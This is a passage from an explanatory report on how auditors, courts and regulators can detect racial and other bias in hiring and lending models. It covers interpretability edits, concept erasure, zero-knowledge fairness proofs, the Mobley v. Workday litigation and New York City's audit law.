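4. moved every state $v$ to the midpoint while the model was running.

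For one trait, the last step is

$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of the state along $u$. If the white average is 6 and the Black average is 2, every applicant moves to 4, and the rest of the state stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, so they weren't fitting the edit to the résumés. Other résumés had no names but listed membership of a college alumni group. On these, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory, and the edit greatly reduced this preference too.

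This is much better evidence of reliance than a probe could give, because the résumés and prompts stayed the same and only the internal direction changed. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased tests moved by at most 1.8%, which suggests that the edit did not close the gap by making the models accept or reject everybody. It is less clear what the direction contains. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can suggest prestige or a region as well as race. They treat the success of the race edit as their best evidence that the models were responding to race, but this assumes that the direction carries race and little else.

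The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by less than half a point for Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far from any value the model normally produces. An auditor who used that edit and looked only at how many decisions changed could have mistaken the damage for reliance on race.

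### Removing a stereotype without removing knowledge

A model may need to recognise race or gender, for example to translate a sentence about a woman. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether an edit can remove stereotypes without harming this ability. Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2-9B to match 400 names to a race or gender, which has a right answer, and to match 41 occupations to a race or gender, which doesn't. They also asked it to match occupations to levels of education.

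They measured stereotyping by comparing the model's answers $P$ with a reference $R$ over the possible categories $c$:

$$KL(P\|R) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}.$$

For race and gender, the reference gives every category an equal share, and for education, the reference is US labour statistics. For gender, the result would be 1 bit if a model assigned every engineer to men, 0.19 bits if it assigned three quarters to men, and zero if it split them evenly.

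The researchers removed up to 100 sparse-autoencoder components from each layer. In one version they chose the components with the largest estimated effect on the answer, and in another those whose activity correlated most closely with a demographic label.

| Components removed | How chosen | Change in the matching bias | Change in name accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | effect on the answer | −6.1% | +0.8% |
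| Race | effect on the answer | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education | effect on the answer | +75.5% | |
| Education | correlation | −30.7% | |

Removing race components considerably weakened the link between race and occupation, while the model could still match names to races. But other ways of choosing components worked badly. Removing only those that met both criteria increased racial bias by over 95% in some cases. Removing one set of race components chosen by correlation reduced name accuracy by 14.5% and barely affected bias.

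Averages also hid differences between occupations. Racial bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters. Without the education components, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for almost every teacher, regardless of the label statistics. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", meaning the model falls back on a common answer when it loses the information it normally uses.

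A model that picked races at random would count as perfectly unbiased on this measure. The accuracy on names makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but the edit may still have damaged what the model knows about occupations. Matching words to groups is also very different from deciding whom to hire.

### Race cues in medical notes

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) studied individual neurons instead of sparse-autoencoder components in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used about 9,900 statements about minority groups, many of them toxic, and 17,281 sentences from hospital notes. Some of the hospital sentences stated the patient's race, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter.

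One study trained probes for race, then searched the last four layers for neurons that push the model's internal state in the direction each probe had found. It interpreted each neuron by listing the words that neuron makes the model more likely to produce. It also measured how active these neurons were on toxic statements, without altering the neurons. Some responded most to text about the group their probe was trained to detect, especially the neurons linked to the Latino probe in Llama and Qwen, but many of those linked to the Asian and Native American probes did not.

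The intervention used the hospital notes. The researchers asked each model to infer from hints alone whether a patient was white, Black or Asian. Llama wrongly classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, and Mistral's most common error was classifying white patients as Black, which it did 16 times.

Hu and colleagues then made the activity of the neurons for the wrongly chosen race strongly negative, multiplying positive values by −5 and negative ones by 5. When they did this to the neurons associated with explicit racial terms, the models stopped giving the wrong label. Qwen correctly classified all the patients it had previously misclassified, Llama about 80% of its own and Mistral 75%.

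These figures make the edit look more successful than it was. All the patients in this test were white, and the edit suppressed one of the two wrong options. A model that could no longer answer "Asian" would often answer "white" by default and be right. The test also left out patients whom the models had classified correctly, so it can't show how many Asian patients the same edit would cause the models to misclassify. It does show that these neurons can control the answer, but the researchers didn't test whether race affects a diagnosis or treatment.

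Stronger edits did more damage. When the multiplier was 20, Qwen gave no usable answer for 63% of the patients, and Mistral increasingly answered "Asian" instead of "white".

Neuron activity was a poor guide to influence. In Llama, neurons linked to indirect hints about Asian patients were more active than those linked to explicit terms, but altering the more active neurons had less effect. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network compensated. They didn't test this by blocking those parts, so the neurons linked to indirect hints may just have had less influence.

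### What does a component stand for?

The label on a component is an interpretation and may be wrong. In the hospital notes, the probe for indirect hints that a patient was white picked out words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language recorded for white patients. An auditor who labeled the probe's direction "white" would misjudge most white people elsewhere. In Shan and Mueller's experiment, the components that most affected the answers responded to formal and technical language, not to explicit mentions of race or gender. They think the model links formal language to competence, and competence to certain groups.

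Ahsan and Wallace (*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, 2025) found a component in Gemma-2 models that was active for Black patients. It responded to both "African American" and "incarceration", so if removing it changed a medical prediction, the model might have been using the patient's race, a mention of prison, or an association between the two. Turning the component up made the models write about Black patients and produce harmful associations, but its effect may be different in ordinary use. Attempts to reduce bias through such components had mixed results.

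*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why these labels matter. A comparison of approval rates needs many decisions and can't show why the model refused a particular applicant. If a component reliably represented one thing, its activity could reveal bias in a single decision.

Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. A particular neuron causes it to choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data was a man and every man was a doctor, the neuron might mean "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from occupation, or it might just mean "male". Both readings fit the training data perfectly, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse could distinguish them.

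Lee and colleagues want an interpretation to meet three standards before anyone relies on it. It must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, including on unfamiliar inputs, and it must predict how the model will behave in new cases. In their assessment, no common family of methods yet meets all three. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable or predictive, and sparse autoencoders as not reproducible. They cite a component linked to refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but did not carry over to ordinary web text.

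An auditor could in principle apply an edit like Karvonen and Marks's to a single applicant. Checking whether a refusal becomes an approval when the model's representation of the applicant is moved to the midpoint between Black and white would be an internal version of the but-for test. The auditor wouldn't have to choose which words on the résumé to change, but would have to know what else the edited direction represents. For an applicant close to the cut-off, almost any edit might change the decision, so the auditor should also try random edits of the same size.

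### Can anyone prove that nothing remains?

A developer who wants to show that a model no longer uses race at all may erase race from the model and confirm that a probe can't find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can easily pass this check while still encoding the trait.

One study used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital for the task of detecting a collapsed lung. The trait to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. After LEACE, a linear probe on the data used for the erasure had an AUC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance, as LEACE guarantees. But on new X-rays, the better of a linear and a nonlinear classifier still detected the tube with an AUC of 0.804. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC was 0.771.

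They also proved that erasing a trait overall conflicts with erasing it among people with the same outcome, whenever the two are associated. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a collapsed lung adds $d$ points to a linear score, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average scores of healthy lungs with and without a tube. LEACE makes the overall averages equal, so

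$$m_1 + 0.88d = m_0 + 0.11d, \qquad m_1 - m_0 = -0.77d.$$

Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube now score lower by $0.77d$. This gap disappears only if $d$ is zero, which would make the score useless for detecting collapsed lungs.

The same applies to a loan model if default rates differ by race. After LEACE has erased race, any linear score that still predicts default must differ on average between some racial groups with the same outcome. This may also be why the gender gap returned in the biography classifier, since that gap is measured between men and women in the same occupation. He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that erases the trait within each outcome group instead. With this version, a linear detector of collapsed lungs regained about three quarters of the accuracy it had lost, but nonlinear classifiers could still find the tube about as well as before.

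These results concern what a model's states encode, and the model might not use any of it. Still, a linear probe's failure to find a trait doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a trait from every possible nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated.

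The editing experiments measured some of the possible failures and left others open.

| Experiment | What the edited part responds to | Backup routes | Damage to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and colleagues (biographies) | not tested beyond gender labels | found after refitting | small loss of accuracy |
| Marks and colleagues | judged by hand | little sign after further training | none overall, accuracy rose |
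| Karvonen and Marks | tested indirectly, with colleges | remaining gaps below 2.5 points | small, but severe with the simpler edit |
| Shan and Mueller | formal and technical language | bias rose for some occupations | name accuracy mostly kept |
| Hu and colleagues | race, places and languages | suspected | severe with strong edits |

None of these studies showed that reliance had fallen to zero. Karvonen and Marks came closest to a realistic test, but they measured average gaps, which can be small even when the model still treats some individuals differently because of race.

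A probe can even fail completely on a model that uses race in every decision. The bank that hid its discrimination made offers to half of each racial group, so an auditor who probed only the last step of its model, where area and interest have already combined into a yes or no, would find no trace of race. LEACE would change nothing there either, because the groups' averages are already equal. Glocker and colleagues' comparison with a perfectly sensitive test doesn't allow for this. The auditor could catch the bank only by examining an earlier layer, where the model still represents the customer's area separately, and altering the area there.

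## How can a check be made dependable?

The researchers who edited the internals of hiring models had downloaded the models and could test them as often as they liked. A rejected applicant or a regulator usually faces a company that holds the model, the data and the results of any tests it has run, and that may publish only the favorable results. Published work has also shown that companies can make explanations of their models misleading. Outsiders therefore need evidence they can verify.

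### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with *query access* can send applications to the model and read its answers, which is enough for a counterfactual test. But the company might use a different model for real applicants, or give its model information that isn't in the applications, such as purchased browsing data.

An auditor who has the model's *weights*, the internal numbers set by training, can run unlimited tests on a fixed copy, train probes and edit internal states. But the auditor can't tell from the weights why a feature predicts the outcome. Default depended only on race in City A and only on area in City B, but the lender's trained model was the same in both. To tell the cities apart, an auditor needs records of the old loans and the borrowers' race.

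| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out | What the auditor still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | whether the changes tried affect the output | effects of changes nobody tried |
| Weights | what the model encodes, and whether editing it changes the output | why a feature predicts, or who chose it |
| Training data with protected traits | whether a feature predicts among people of the same race, and whether another model would do as well | anyone's motives |
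| Emails, meeting notes and logs | who chose a feature and why, and which applicants the model scored | effects that nobody measured |

### Proving something about a secret model

Companies often refuse to hand over a model's weights because the weights are trade secrets. But cryptography lets a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the weights.

1. The lender *commits* to its model. It combines the weights $w$ with a random number $r$ and publishes $c = H(w, r)$, where $H$ is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from $c$, and the lender can't feasibly find a second model that gives the same $c$.
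2. The lender and the auditor agree on a claim, for example that approval rates for men and women in a certain set of applications differ by at most two percentage points.
3. Software turns the calculation that would check this claim into a long list of additions and multiplications.
4. The lender does the calculation and produces a proof that every step is correct and that it used the weights behind $c$.
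5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

This is a *zero-knowledge proof*. Many such systems represent the calculation as polynomials, so a false calculation gives a different polynomial from a correct one. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. Once the lender has fixed its answer, the auditor picks one of $p$ possible points at random, and a false answer passes with probability at most $d/p$. If $d$ is a million and $p$ is $2^{61}$, that is about one in two trillion. The lender also mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals give no information about the weights.

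Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, built a system of this kind for fully connected neural networks, a simple and common design. It certifies individual decisions. Suppose an applicant has permitted features $x$ and sex $s$. The certificate gives a distance $\varepsilon$ such that

$$f(x', s') = f(x, s) \quad \text{whenever } \lVert x' - x \rVert \leq \varepsilon, \text{ for every } s'.$$

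The applicant then knows that changing the sex column alone would not have changed the decision.

OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), compares groups and works with any classifier that produces a score. The company commits to a model and a set of test applications, adjusts the model until its outcomes for different groups meet a chosen standard, and proves that the outcomes meet it. An auditor can later check that real decisions came from the certified model by testing only a random sample. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 would miss all of them with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, even if the company had made ten million decisions.

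*FairZK* (2025) saves time by calculating a measure of fairness from the model's weights and summary figures about the inputs, instead of running the model on test applications. Producing a proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million weights. Many credit models are smaller, but Gemma 3 12B, the language model in the mortgage test, is about 250 times larger.

### What a certificate leaves out

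A proof that a model meets a fairness standard doesn't show that the model ignores race. The bank that hid its discrimination behind matching totals could prove that its offer rates were equal. It could also prove that changing a race column would make no difference, because it sorted people by zip code instead.

Meeting the standard may require using a forbidden feature. An employer that equalises its outcomes by setting a different cut-off for each race has a valid certificate but violates the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

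The proof also can't show that the test data are any good. A company could choose applications unlike the ones it receives, or label applicants' race wrongly, and still produce a correct proof. It would be safer for a regulator to choose the applications, but only after the company has committed to its model, so that the company can't tailor the model to them.

### The claims in *Mobley v. Workday*

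In the leading American lawsuit over hiring software, the two sides have spent years arguing about who may see ordinary records, with no cryptographic proof involved. Workday sells human-resources software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

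Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that one plaintiff's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. But the models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Morehouse graduates.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him revise it. In July 2024 she rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed his disparate-impact claims based on race, age and disability to proceed. Workday was not the employer, so Mobley had to argue that it acted as the employers' agent. Lin found this plausible because Workday's customers allegedly delegate "traditional hiring functions, including rejecting applicants" to its software.

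In May 2025 Lin provisionally let people over 40 bring the age claim together. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes a tool, Candidate Skills Match, that extracts skills from a job advertisement and a résumé and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that this is not a recommendation and that employers can turn the tool off. Lin held that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all of them. She applied a lenient standard that depends mainly on the allegations, so the order does not establish that the tool discriminates. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

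Mobley also alleged that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics, the game-based tests in Bommasani and colleagues' study. Workday said that it only connects employers to such outside products, but it introduced no evidence for this.

### Who may see the evidence

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the tools disadvantage particular groups, and for that they need records. In 2025 Mobley asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluations belonged to. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this. She asked for further arguments about the company's other test records, but the plaintiffs' lawyers never submitted any arguments. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence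 indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

The plaintiffs tried again, and Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Data, code and results from Workday's bias tests | attorney-client privilege protects them |
| Job applicants' records, which belong to Workday's customers | Workday does not have to produce them |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Workday must produce them |

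The plaintiffs argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts or computer code. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, reports Beeler's answer that raw data are not privileged, but a lawyer's choice of which data to test, and how, can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were done for legal advice and that it had never given the results to a regulator. The plaintiffs also pointed to a public "AI Fact Sheet" in which Workday said it tests for bias, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Lin left the ruling in place on 24 June.

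CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that the decision on applicants' records depended on Workday's contracts, under which customers own their data. The plaintiffs can still subpoena the customers. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

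The workforce reports are a poor substitute because the standard federal report counts employees by race, sex and type of job, but does not show who applied or how the software scored applicants. Beeler considered the reports relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

The privilege ruling lets a company learn whether its model discriminates without telling anyone else. Maatman's law firm, Duane Morris, advises companies to put lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay privileged. In June, Workday told Reuters that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" (reprinted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Outsiders can't check that statement while the tests stay secret. If Workday relied on the results in court, it would risk having to disclose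 the data behind them.

### What has happened since

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, even for applicants who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that state law can hold an employer's agent directly liable for its own conduct. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

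In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can bring such claims, so the age claim could still fail on that point.

The plaintiffs asked in September to represent all affected applicants in a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it.

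Both points follow partly from the missing records. If the software had published a commitment to each score when producing it, the two sides could now establish which applicants it had scored.

Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little. People join such a lawsuit after employers reject them, so they would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the feature made rejection much more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, including those who got jobs.

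Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### New York City's compulsory audits

A legislature can avoid the problem of privilege by making companies publish their test results. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

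The auditor calculates the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule, for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit. It also doesn't require figures for age or disability, so these audits would not supply the missing evidence on Mobley's age claim. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. Pooling may hide disparities in particular jobs, as the overall figures for the pymetrics models did.

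In 2024 a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no qualifying tool or is ignoring the law.

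Enforcement has also been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day. But a December 2025 audit by the New York State comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints, which applicants can't make about a tool they don't know exists.

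### Testing for race requires data on race

An auditor needs to know people's race to compare selection rates by race, or to check whether zip code predicts default among people of the same race. Companies often don't have this information, and the law may stop them from collecting it, as it does for most American loans. Auditors then have to estimate race from names and addresses.

Wrong guesses about race can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The groups are equal in size, and an auditor guesses each person's race correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the lender's decisions. The approval rate is then $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 42 = 56.4\%$ for people labelled white and 45.6% for those labelled Black. The ratio rises to 0.81, so the lender appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule when it actually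 fails it. If the auditor guesses race from an address that the model also uses, the errors can instead exaggerate the gap.

European data-protection law places special restrictions on using information about race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not about sex or age. The EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use the restricted data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must control who has access, record why they needed the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. When EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the Act's high-risk duties, they kept the "strictly necessary" standard, although the European Commission had proposed a looser one. They also extended the permission to other AI systems and to companies that use AI.

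A developer that relies on the exception is not allowed to give anyone else access to the data. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder for an outside auditor to check the developer's figures. The developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without sharing the data, that it had calculated the figures correctly. The auditor would still have to trust the developer's labels for each person's race or religion.

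## Would the evidence justify a feature in law?

Suppose an auditor with all the access they need proves that a hiring model gives applicants lower scores if they attended a two-year college. This proof doesn't show whether those applicants do the job any worse, or whether the employer may count the college against them.

Each of these conclusions needs different support. Counterfactual tests and edits to internal states can show that the model relies on the college. A validation study, which compares scores with job performance, is needed to find out whether the college serves the employer's aim. Whether the employer may rely on the college depends on a legal rule, so two employers with the same model and evidence can get different answers.

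Karvonen and Marks's experiments provide evidence that hiring models relied on race, but they had no data on how any applicant would have performed, so their results can't show whether the models chose well. An employer can validate a hiring test without knowing which features produced its scores. The Uniform Guidelines, as the Office of Legal Counsel explains, recognise three kinds of validation study, which show that scores predict important parts of the work, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the work requires. Even when a model's scores predict well overall, it may use a feature that adds nothing to their accuracy. Finding out requires removing that feature's influence and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

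### When any plausible reason will do

A state agency defending an ordinary feature under rational basis review seldom needs evidence of what its model relies on, because its lawyers can defend whatever feature the model uses. Such evidence matters more when a court is deciding which test to apply. A challenger who proves that the model sorts people by race itself can argue for strict scrutiny, which the agency would probably fail.

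The evidence might also help to expose prejudice. An auditor could repeat the comparison in *Cleburne* by giving a model two permit applications that are identical except that one building would house people with intellectual disabilities and the other would house students. If the model refused only the home for disabled people, the city would have to explain the difference. But a court would still need some reason to attribute the prejudice to the city's officials.

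### Whose reason counts?

Under heightened scrutiny, *Virginia* requires the government to give the reason it actually had. *Feeney* requires a challenger to prove a discriminatory purpose. A model component that responds to women's names can lower a score without having any aim. Only people have reasons and purposes, so even a complete account of the model's internal workings couldn't supply the government's reason or prove a discriminatory purpose.

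*Beyond Intent* (2021), a *Harvard Law Review* note about risk scores in sentencing, argues that looking for human purpose works poorly for complex models. A judge who reads a score didn't choose its features or weights. The designers chose the training data and the goal, but may be unable to explain how the finished system works. That fairly describes the weights, but people still decide which version of a model to adopt and whether to keep it.

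Suppose an agency receives an audit report and leaves its model unchanged. If the report showed only that Black applicants do worse, the agency can say, as Massachusetts did in *Feeney*, that it acted in spite of the effect. The agency will find this harder to say if the report showed that the model sorts people by race. An official who learns that a clerk is sorting files by race and tells the clerk to continue has approved a racial classification, which *Feeney* treats as presumptively invalid regardless of motive.

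Education law offers a partial precedent for treating knowledge as enough for liability. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a school board can be liable for sex discrimination if it knows that one pupil is severely harassing another and is deliberately indifferent to it. The board doesn't have to share the harasser's motive. The precedent is only partial because a model, unlike the harasser, has no motive.

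Knowing what its model uses can also help an agency. If the agency learns in March that its model uses sex, and decides in April to keep that feature for a stated purpose, it has a genuine reason for the decisions it makes from April onwards, but not for earlier ones.

Design choices can be better evidence of purpose. Suppose a contractor offers an agency two equally accurate models, with an analysis showing that only one of them relies on race. If officials read the analysis and chose the model that relies on race without a good explanation, a court could infer that they wanted it to do so.

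*Beyond Intent* would not require evidence of this kind. It proposes that courts infer purpose from a large unequal effect combined with a process that is easy to abuse, as the Supreme Court has done in jury selection. *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned a Texas county whose population was 79.1% Mexican American. Over 11 years, only 339 of the 870 people it summoned for grand juries were Mexican American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of

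$$\sqrt{870 \times 0.791 \times 0.209} \approx 12.$$

The shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. Officials had also chosen the names at their own discretion, and the Court required the state to rebut the inference of discrimination.

Under the note's proposal, a racial gap in the scores of an opaque commercial model could shift the burden in the same way. But a random draw, though a reasonable benchmark for a jury list, is a poor one for risk scores or hiring, because people differ in the traits being assessed. The Court has also become less willing to infer purpose in voting cases, which the note also uses as a basis for its proposal. *Alexander* and *Callais* require challengers to rule out innocent explanations.

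Title VII comes closer to treating reliance alone as a violation, since the test in *Manhart* was whether sex had made the difference. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Supreme Court held that the company's wish to protect future children didn't make the policy neutral. If changing an applicant's sex changes the decision, a counterfactual test might seem to prove the same kind of violation.

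However, the employers in both cases had written sex into their policies. Where an employer hasn't, disparate treatment usually requires proof of a discriminatory motive, and it is unsettled how courts should treat a distinction that a model learned from data. The applicant can argue that an employer that adopts a formula has decided to treat people according to it, even without reading it. The employer will reply that it can't intend a distinction it doesn't know about. The answer affects how much an applicant can win, because Title VII allows compensatory damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. Sargeant and Magnusson explain that direct discrimination in Britain doesn't depend on motive, so an applicant with the same test result would be in a better position there.

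### Which practice caused the disparity?

An applicant who brings a disparate-impact claim doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, but does have to identify the practice that caused the unequal effect. The Office of Legal Counsel would make applicants do this when they file suit, usually before they have seen the employer's records. Its practical argument is that an employer can't justify a practice nobody has identified.

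The opinion doesn't discuss the exception in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)(i) for decision processes whose elements can't be separated. The applicant has to prove that the exception applies.

Applicants can lose on this point if good records exist. In *Pippen v. State* (2014), 14 African American plaintiffs challenged hiring across Iowa's state government. According to the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, departments used different steps, such as a second résumé screen or a typing test. Their paper files used a number to link each applicant to their results. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs, who had not shown that the steps could not be analysed separately.

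If an interpretability tool reports how much each feature adds to a racial gap, an employer could argue that the features are separable and that the applicant should have challenged a specific one. The employer might also use the tool to try to prove that a specific practice did not cause the disparity. If it succeeds, the Act doesn't require it to justify that practice.

Applicants have a good answer in the history of the 1991 Act. Congress named one memorandum as the only legislative history that courts may use on this point. The memorandum says that "functionally-integrated practices" which are components of the same test may be analysed as one practice. Its example is the height and weight rules in *Dothard*. Height is easy to separate from weight, but Alabama used both to measure strength. The features in a hiring score are also components of one test, so an applicant could name the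 score as the practice without proving that its features cannot be separated.

Sometimes there is also no single right answer to how much each feature contributes. Suppose a model rejects only people who have both a career break and a long commute. If 20% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants have both, the gap in rejection rates is 15 percentage points. The whole gap would disappear if the model treated everyone as having no career break, or if it treated everyone as living nearby. Measured this way, each feature accounts for all 15 points, and their contributions add up to 30. A Shapley calculation would assign 7.5 points to each, but only because its rules require the shares to add up to 15.

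The exception is therefore least useful to applicants when hiring has distinct stages, such as a screen, a test and an interview, because anyone with the records can compare pass rates at each stage without looking inside a model. For features inside a single score, employers can use interpretability to make a new argument, but not a strong one. The argument would be weaker still if the employer kept its own bias tests secret, because the employer would be blaming applicants for not doing an analysis that it had made harder.

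### Would a judge admit the evidence?

Before an expert can tell a jury about their experiments on a model, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side calling the expert to persuade the judge that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that judges may ask about a method, none of which is decisive alone. They include whether anyone has tested the method and published the results for peer review, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

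| Question | Counterfactual tests | Feature attribution | Edits to internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | yes, with new cases and identical repeats | yes, by changing the features it highlights | yes, with random edits as a control |
| Is the error rate known? | an auditor can estimate the role of chance | it varies by tool and model | mostly not |
| Do standards exist? | established statistics, but no agreed choice of cues | competing conventions | none that are settled |
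| Does the field accept it? | yes, for showing a response to the cue | widely used, but its meaning is disputed | still disputed |

Counterfactual tests do best, but they can still fail on relevance. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) lets a judge exclude an expert's opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. A well-run experiment with invented résumés may be weak evidence of why a model rejected a real applicant two years earlier, especially if the vendor has changed the model since.

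Edits to internal states face more objections. Lee and colleagues note that an edit often changes several behaviours at once, and may work on one input but not on a similar one. Different components can also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. The components that a sparse autoencoder finds depend partly on its training text, so two competent experts could analyse the same model and present different components in court.

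The error rate also determines how far a positive result can be trusted. Arcuschin and colleagues caught 85% of the biases they had planted. Suppose a method with that success rate examines 1,000 hiring models, of which 100 rely on race. It flags 85 of those. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, or 45 models, most of the flagged models do rely on race. If it wrongly flags 20%, or 180 models, most don't. Researchers could measure the false alarm rate by running the method on models they had trained not to use the trait.

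Courts have more experience with statistics and forensic software than with models' internal states. In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education* (2014), the agency claimed that a company's credit checks disproportionately screened out Black applicants. The company hadn't recorded applicants' race, so the agency's expert had people guess it from driving-licence photographs. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of this evidence, calling the method "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself". An expert who labels a model component "race" after reading some of the texts that activate it could face a similar objection.

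Software can be admissible even if few jurors could follow its calculations. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), another federal appeals court allowed evidence from STRmix, a program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Researchers had tested it and published error rates, and many laboratories used it. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), however, a Washington state trial judge excluded a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because experts in forensic video had not accepted the technique.

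### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a party offers a system's output without an expert, for instance when a personnel manager brings a vendor's fairness report to court. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to such output. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, revised the proposal in May after public comment.

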